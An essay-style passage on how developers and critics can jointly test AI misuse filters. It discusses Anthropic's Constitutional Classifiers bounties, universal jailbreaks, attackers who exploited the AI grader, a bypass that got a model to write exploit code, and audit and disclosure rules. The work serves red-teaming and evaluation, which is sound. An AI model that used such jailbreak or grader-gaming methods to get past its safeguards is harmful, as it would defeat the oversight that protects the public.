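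An exchange about image classifiers shows what can go wrong when opponents don't check each other's work in advance. In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines a classifier's judgements from several of its layers and from copies of the picture at several resolutions. That November, Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported that an adaptive attack cut its accuracy on a standard set of pictures from 62 to 4 percent. Fort replied in January 2025 that a mistake in the attack's code had allowed changes to the pictures up to 20 times larger than the rules permitted. After correcting the mistake, the critics reported an accuracy of 11 percent.

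The critics were right that the defence was weak, but their first figure came from an attack that violated the threat model. Their mistake favoured the result they expected, which may be why they didn't notice it. If Fort had been able to inspect the attack before publication, one check on the size of the changes would have caught the mistake.

### A joint test of the filter

A company may say that its filter stops novices, while a critic says that the filter doesn't work. If the critic is thinking of experts with a month to spare, both could be right. They do disagree if both are thinking of novices with one weekend.

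The company then has to provide a working copy of the filter and confirm that it matches the one in the product on sale. An easy way to check is to send the same 50 requests to both and see whether they block the same ones. The critic accepts the threat model and the attack budget, and lets the company check that the attackers' tools stay within them.

They agree to recruit 30 novices, who will work separately, and they write down their predictions.

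| | Company | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of such people who get past the filter | 3% | 30% |
| Result that would change its mind | 6 or more of the 30 succeed | 2 or fewer succeed |
| What it would then say in public | The filter does not reliably stop novices | The filter stops most novices |

This is a good test of their disagreement. There is a 94 percent chance that two or fewer will succeed if the company's figure is right, and a 92 percent chance that six or more will if the critic's is right. With three, four or five successes, neither side would have to change its view, and each could then propose one more experiment.

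The predictions also make it easier to see when someone comes up with a new reason to dismiss an unwelcome result. Suppose, for simplicity, that the true share must be either the company's 3 percent or the critic's 30 percent, and that the critic gives the company's figure a 20 percent chance of being right. Two or fewer successes among the 30 people are about 445 times as likely if the company is right, so this result should raise the critic's confidence in the company's figure from 20 percent to about 99 percent. But the critic may decide afterwards that these people were so inept that they would have failed against any filter. The result is then equally likely under both figures, and the critic's confidence stays at 20 percent.

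The critic could be right, so they should raise the objection before the test. The two sides could also give the attackers a filter with a planted gap, and agree beforehand how many of the 30 must find it for a pass to count.

The people who care most about the outcome can leave the daily work to others. Participants in Isch and colleagues' survey recommended including junior researchers, who tend to be less committed to either theory, and a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter in the survey analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which.

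### Objections

Adversarial collaborations are slow. Most of Isch and colleagues' participants found them harder than ordinary projects, mainly because the sides argued at length over methods. The consciousness study took seven years from first plans to full publication. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires expert intuition, spent six or seven years on a paper on when to trust it. A company might replace its filter several times in that period.

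But the Linda experiments needed only short questionnaires, and a weekend of attacks on a filter is closer in effort to those than to recording from inside people's brains. Mellers and colleagues also recommend strict deadlines, because delays lead to conflict. Opponents would spend some of the effort arguing anyway, and one participant in the survey had found the usual exchange of article, comment and reply more confrontational and less constructive than collaborating. Designing a test together for every filter would still be wasteful. It makes most sense when earlier tests have contradicted one another, or when a company wants to rely on the filter to justify releasing a dangerous model.

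The sides may also compromise on a design that tests neither view. If the company wants novices and the critic wants experts, for example, they might settle on computer science students, whose success or failure wouldn't refute either claim. The consciousness study included a compromise like this for some predictions, which a theory didn't fail as long as just one feature of a picture, such as its category, behaved as predicted. Asking each side to name in advance a result that would change its mind is a partial safeguard, because the design is useless if neither can. It also helps to give each side its own experiment, as Mellers and colleagues did, instead of blending the two.

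Friendly rivals may also go easy on each other. Kahneman's opponents generally ended up on better terms with him than when they started, and Isch and colleagues' participants advised choosing opponents who are open, calm and generous. That advice is sensible for finishing a project, but it could also select people who would rather not embarrass each other. The conclusion that both sides were partly right is comfortable for everyone and often true, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the test was too lenient.

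The risk is greater in AI, where two companies may compete for customers but both benefit if the public believes their products are safe. A critic who hopes to work for the company has a similar conflict of interest. The best protection is to choose a critic who has already said in public that the filter fails, and whose reputation would suffer if they tested it too gently. Disclosing payments and giving other researchers access to the logs would also help.

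A company that suspects its filter is bad can refuse to take part. Isch and colleagues suspect that scientists with weak theories do this, which may be one reason none of their participants reported a clear defeat. They suggest recruiting someone who knows the theory well but has less at stake. For a filter on sale to the public, that could be a former engineer at the company, although the company might then dispute the set-up. Refusal is weak evidence against a filter, because companies may also refuse for innocent reasons, such as cost.

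Berger reports that Tetlock has a deeper doubt about whether the method will work on questions with high political stakes, because the two sides may fear different mistakes and so demand different amounts of proof. The same could happen with the filter, since the company mainly fears losing a good product and the critic mainly fears a poisoning. They could agree that two novices in 30 got through and still disagree about whether that is too many. More experiments won't settle that, so the joint article should report the agreed number separately from the decision about release.

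## Who decides the result and how disputes are settled

Someone has to judge the result using the plan that the company and the critic agreed on. An attacker may get half a recipe for the poison, or use a feature the plan doesn't cover, and the two sides will disagree about whether the attack succeeded. If the company settles such disagreements itself, outsiders have little reason to trust a pass.

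### Five jobs in one test

A test of the filter involves five jobs: building the filter, attacking it, scoring the responses, applying the decision rule, and deciding whether to release the chatbot. Some combinations of these jobs give whoever holds them a reason to do one badly.

| Jobs combined | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|
| Building and attacking | The attacker would rather not find anything |
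| Building and scoring | The scorer would like half a recipe to count as harmless |
| Attacking and scoring | The scorer would like half a recipe to count as a success, especially if successes earn a prize |
| Scoring and applying the decision rule | The scorer may know that one more success would change the verdict |
| Applying the decision rule and deciding on release | Someone keen to release the chatbot may treat an undecided result as a pass |

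The builders should still attack their own filter before the test, but their failure to break it shouldn't be the main evidence that it works. One person can both score the responses and apply the rule if they score every response before counting the scores.

The decision to release the chatbot can depend on things the test doesn't measure, such as how useful the chatbot is to chemists. Releasing it after its filter fails the test may be a mistake, but customers will know about the failure if the company admits it instead of calling it a pass.

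A small team can't find five separate groups. If it can bring in only one outsider, that person should score the borderline responses and settle disputes, like the neutral arbiter in the psychology experiments.

### Anthropic's bounties

A bounty pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic has run several on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained from written rules about what a model may and may not discuss. These bounties mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced in advance that the target was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of questions. Someone with no training who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't check the answers, so one reliable method is much more useful to them than a few isolated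 successes.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, in which Anthropic invited 405 people and about 183 took an active part. These participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions. An answer counted if an AI grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and paid $95,000 in total. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, so the main reported result was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

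A different criterion would have changed the reported result. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the choice of goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also have shown worrying gaps. But when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions. They also found that the best attackers had mostly exploited the grader, for instance with long answers that scored well but were less useful than they looked.

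Because Anthropic had announced its criterion, nobody could accuse it of choosing one to suit the results. The criterion also fits cases where an attacker needs every step, but it would be wrong for a harm that a single answer can cause. This prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use. Sharma and colleagues state this clearly in the paper, but the headline omits it.

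In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic ruled that one of them had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case and two did not meet the contest's definition. A report could therefore accurately say either that four people got past every question or that one person found a universal jailbreak, and a five-day contest would have had no winner. Anthropic had built the filter, written the questions, run the grader and made the rulings. It paid prizes to all four people, a total of $55,000, so ruling against some of them did not save it money.

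*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further rounds, again with eight questions. The paper calls an attack high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of the eight with half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks reported as universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
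| Classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The version for public use withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks while flagging 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, down from 44 percent for the first prototype. But the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak again depends on the definition. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field, and the one high-risk attack met that definition.

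The numbers are also small. If the public version were as easy to break as the earlier design, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding no more than one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries. A bounty also tests a mitigation only against the people who enter. Experts working outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

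### Was the attack within the rules?

Suppose one of the 30 novices gets past the chatbot's filter using advice from another company's chatbot. The plan doesn't mention this method, and the company whose filter is being tested objects. The referee should ask whether the person described in the threat model could have done the same, not whether the company expected it. A novice with a weekend to spare can easily consult another free chatbot, so the success counts. It wouldn't count if the novice had used internal documents from a friend at the company, because the threat model rules out inside knowledge.

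If the threat model doesn't settle whether a disputed attack counts, the referee should report the result with and without it. An attack that breaks the rules doesn't change the verdict, but the company and readers still need to know about it.

Rules can also give attackers advantages they wouldn't have in real life. In Anthropic's trials, attackers could find out which of their answers had passed the grader, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the recipe to find out whether it worked. Anthropic allowed this to learn more about its filter's weaknesses. A company that accepts such a rule can mention it when reporting the result, but can't use it to disqualify a winner.

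### Was the answer harmful enough?

In June 2026 a disagreement over this question led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

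Nobody disputed that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but people disagreed about whether they had obtained anything dangerous. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the security expert Katie Moussouris examined the finding and thought the bypass was easy, but argued that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and re-examine its analysis.

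Anthropic had given Moussouris the researchers' report, according to CyberScoop. The conclusion may still be right, but it would have been more credible if both sides had chosen the reviewer and supplied the evidence.

The two sides also had no agreed scale of severity. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, running from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things:

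- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which reviewers may raise but not lower. This stops a company from reducing a high score later, but not from giving low scores in the first place. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes. Developers have an obvious interest in how such scales rate jailbreaks, so the developers' critics should help write them.

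Severity can also change while the model's answer stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the score is zero. The plan should therefore specify which tools the attacker is assumed to have, and as of what date.

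Before the test, the two sides could ask a chemist to score 20 sample answers about the poison, including several borderline ones, and explain each score. The scorers would use these as a guide and send new borderline cases to the same chemist, whose ruling would be final. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) also recommends scoring the request separately from the response. A useless answer to a dangerous request would then look less bad than a useful one.

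### Was the filter faulty?

One report in Anthropic's first bounty seemed to answer all ten questions. Anthropic investigated and found a mistake in the software around the classifier. After the classifier flagged an answer as harmful, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. Anthropic decided this was not a failure of the classifier and left the headline unchanged.

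The ruling is fair if the claim being tested is that the classifier recognises harmful answers, since it recognised this one, but unfair if the claim is that the product keeps harmful answers from users. Sharma and colleagues disclose the incident and conclude that testers should attack the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

A company that blames a successful attack on a fault should have to identify the fault in the logs and correct only that. The attackers then repeat the same attack. If it still works, the original success counts. If it fails, the report should say that the filter's method stopped the attack but the product as supplied did not.

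The referee should look just as hard for faults that helped the company. In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on one question. Anthropic reported this, estimated that the refusals changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of all submissions, and re-graded the work of two people who had stopped one question short of the end.

### After a patch

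After an attack succeeds, the company will probably fix the filter and want to consider the matter closed. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure shows that the classifier works against an attack Anthropic already knew about, but it is little evidence of how well it will work against the next one.

Suppose the chatbot's filter has 20 separate weaknesses, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in a weekend. The chance of finding at least one is 88 percent. The company then patches one weakness, and the attack that used it never works again. With 19 left, the chance of finding at least one is still 86 percent. If that had been the filter's only weakness, the patch would have cut the chance from 10 percent to zero. Replaying the old attack would fail in both cases, so the attackers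 have to search again to distinguish them.

Anthropic redesigned its classifiers to deal with two kinds of attack on the earlier design. In later trials, attackers still found a universal jailbreak, although it took 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four found against the earlier design. So the redesign probably helped but didn't solve the problem.

A patch can also cause new problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company therefore has to repeat both the attacks and the test of whether the filter makes the chatbot less useful.

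A patched filter deserves a new test, but the number of retests should be limited, because a company that keeps patching and testing may eventually pass by luck. Each retest should use fresh requests, the full attack budget and at least some new attackers, because the previous attackers may keep returning to ideas that worked before. The company should publish every result, including failures, and the two sides should agree on a stricter pass mark for repeated tests.

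### What outsiders may see and publish

The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards divide the work into five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes those safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans further checks after release, and explains why all this is sufficient. The steps are sensible, but a developer that carried them out alone would build the safeguards, choose the evidence and judge it.

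*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' claims using information the public can't see. Depending on the audit, they would examine models' inner workings, training processes and records of how the company makes decisions, and would interview staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, who would read it at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers.

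Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, which they say is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

Developers currently have a lot of influence over when outside assessments with confidential access happen, what they cover and what gets published. Under the proposal, the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The full report would go to its board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Assessors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed, so a company couldn't use an audit of an old filter to advertise a new one.

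Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted it. But the problem it describes is real. For example, Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also cites Anthropic for this verdict. A verdict is more convincing when the evaluator publishes it, along with the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

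Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### A proposed code for safety research

Navaie proposed rules for the research itself in July 2026. The Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment doesn't certify that a system is safe. It aims to make claims about safety easier for other people to check. It has eight principles, on which a reviewer scores a paper from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met):

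- release enough material for others to examine the work, or explain what is missing and why
- report failures, funding and conflicts of interest
- make no claim stronger than the evidence
- have someone independent verify the main claim
- keep data, code and models available and labelled by version
- have people attack the result in a structured way
- list what remains uncertain
- say which decisions the result can and can't support

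The duties grow with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work mainly have to label conjecture as conjecture and list uncertainties, but anyone who uses a result to justify releasing a system has to follow all eight principles.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to find out how far current research falls short. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The 95 percent interval for the share of papers that cite such a check runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, and Navaie argues that even the upper end would mean the practice is uncommon.

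That may well be true, but ten papers are weak evidence for it. Navaie coded all ten alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed, and the interval allows for luck in the choice of papers but not for coding mistakes. A paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main claim, because replications usually come later, so it would be better to check what other researchers published afterwards. Navaie calls the ten papers a pilot and has registered a study of at least 30, with two coders.

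The paper's abstract also reports an agreement score of 0.79, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score comes from a separate exercise in which Navaie's team applied the eight principles to eight well-known papers and a second person rescored three of them. It suggests that two people can apply the principles in much the same way, but it is based on only 24 pairs of marks and doesn't make the ten-paper pilot more reliable. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that score well are right more often.

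### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when a test's result is undecided. If the company bears it, the chatbot stays off the market until the filter passes, but if the critic bears it, the company can release the chatbot and keep it on the market until someone shows that the filter fails.

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. It knows the system best and keeps the profits, while other people would suffer from a poisoning. It also controls who can test the system, and critics can't easily prove that a filter fails if they aren't allowed to test it. Navaie adds that some harms can't be undone, and wants researchers to examine each safety claim as though it were false. Safety cases also put the burden on the developer. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offers a structure for arguing that the risk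 from a system with hacking abilities is acceptable.

One argument against this is that a critic can always demand another test, because failed attacks never prove that the next one will fail. Keeping a product off the market can also do harm. Moussouris complained that the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 deprived defenders of tools for finding and fixing bugs before attackers could exploit those bugs. Large companies can also afford years of testing that would bankrupt a small one.

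These are good reasons to limit what the developer has to prove, but poor reasons to make the public bear the risk until a critic succeeds. One way to set a limit is to ask for no more than other companies already do. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a minimum standard built only from defences that developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI also tested four models under identical conditions. Testers broke the defences of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The makers of the first two would find it hard to claim that better protection is impossible. But a standard based on common practice could be too low if every company's defences are poor.

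The burden should also depend on the harm. If the filter is meant to prevent poisonings, the company should have to pass the agreed test before releasing the chatbot, and should wait if the result is undecided. For a filter against bad language, the company can release the chatbot first and fix problems as users report them. The three-verdict table already requires much stronger evidence for poisonings.

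Once the filter has passed the test, a critic who still says it doesn't work should have to produce an attack that the person described in the threat model could carry out. The company should then have to fix the weakness and test again, or show the referee why the attack doesn't count.

### Results too dangerous to publish

A successful attack on the poison filter gives the attackers both a dangerous attack method and a dangerous poison recipe. The simplest precaution is to choose questions whose answers do little damage if they leak. Sharma and colleagues did this in the first bounty, using questions that covered dangerous subjects but were not themselves hazardous to share.

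When that isn't possible, Navaie suggests four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, access for approved outsiders only, and publication after a delay. A delay suits an attack that the company can patch. No patch can make a recipe harmless, so only approved outsiders should ever have access to it.

Secrecy can also hide embarrassing results, so Navaie wants a committee to approve each restriction. Its members would give their names, publicly record what kind of material they withheld, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new. One weakness is that the lead researcher sits on the first committee and so helps decide whether their own evidence stays hidden. It would be better for the researcher to give evidence but not vote.

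The plan for the chatbot's test already lists what the evaluator will publish, and the company shouldn't be able to have any of it removed. The company should get a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and repair the filter before the evaluator publishes. Without a limit, a company could delay a bad result until it had replaced the product.

### Paying the evaluator

Evaluators who depend on the company for their next contract have a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks them to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

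Bounties have the opposite bias, because attackers earn money by succeeding. This encourages them to try harder, but also to exploit the scoring, as they did in Anthropic's first trial. Sharma and colleagues note that attackers were paid for answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

Navaie suggests that organisations funding safety research set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for trying to refute important claims, and that a lottery choose some of the claims for independent checking. The evaluator would then have no obligation to the company, and the company couldn't steer scrutiny away from its weakest claim. Someone would still have to persuade companies to give these evaluators access.

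If the company that makes the chatbot has to pay for the test, it can deposit the whole fee with a third party before the attacks begin. The evaluator would receive the same amount whatever the result, and the company and the critic would draw the evaluator's name at random from a list they had both approved. The evaluator might still hope for future work from the industry, but could no longer win the company's next contract by being lenient in this test.
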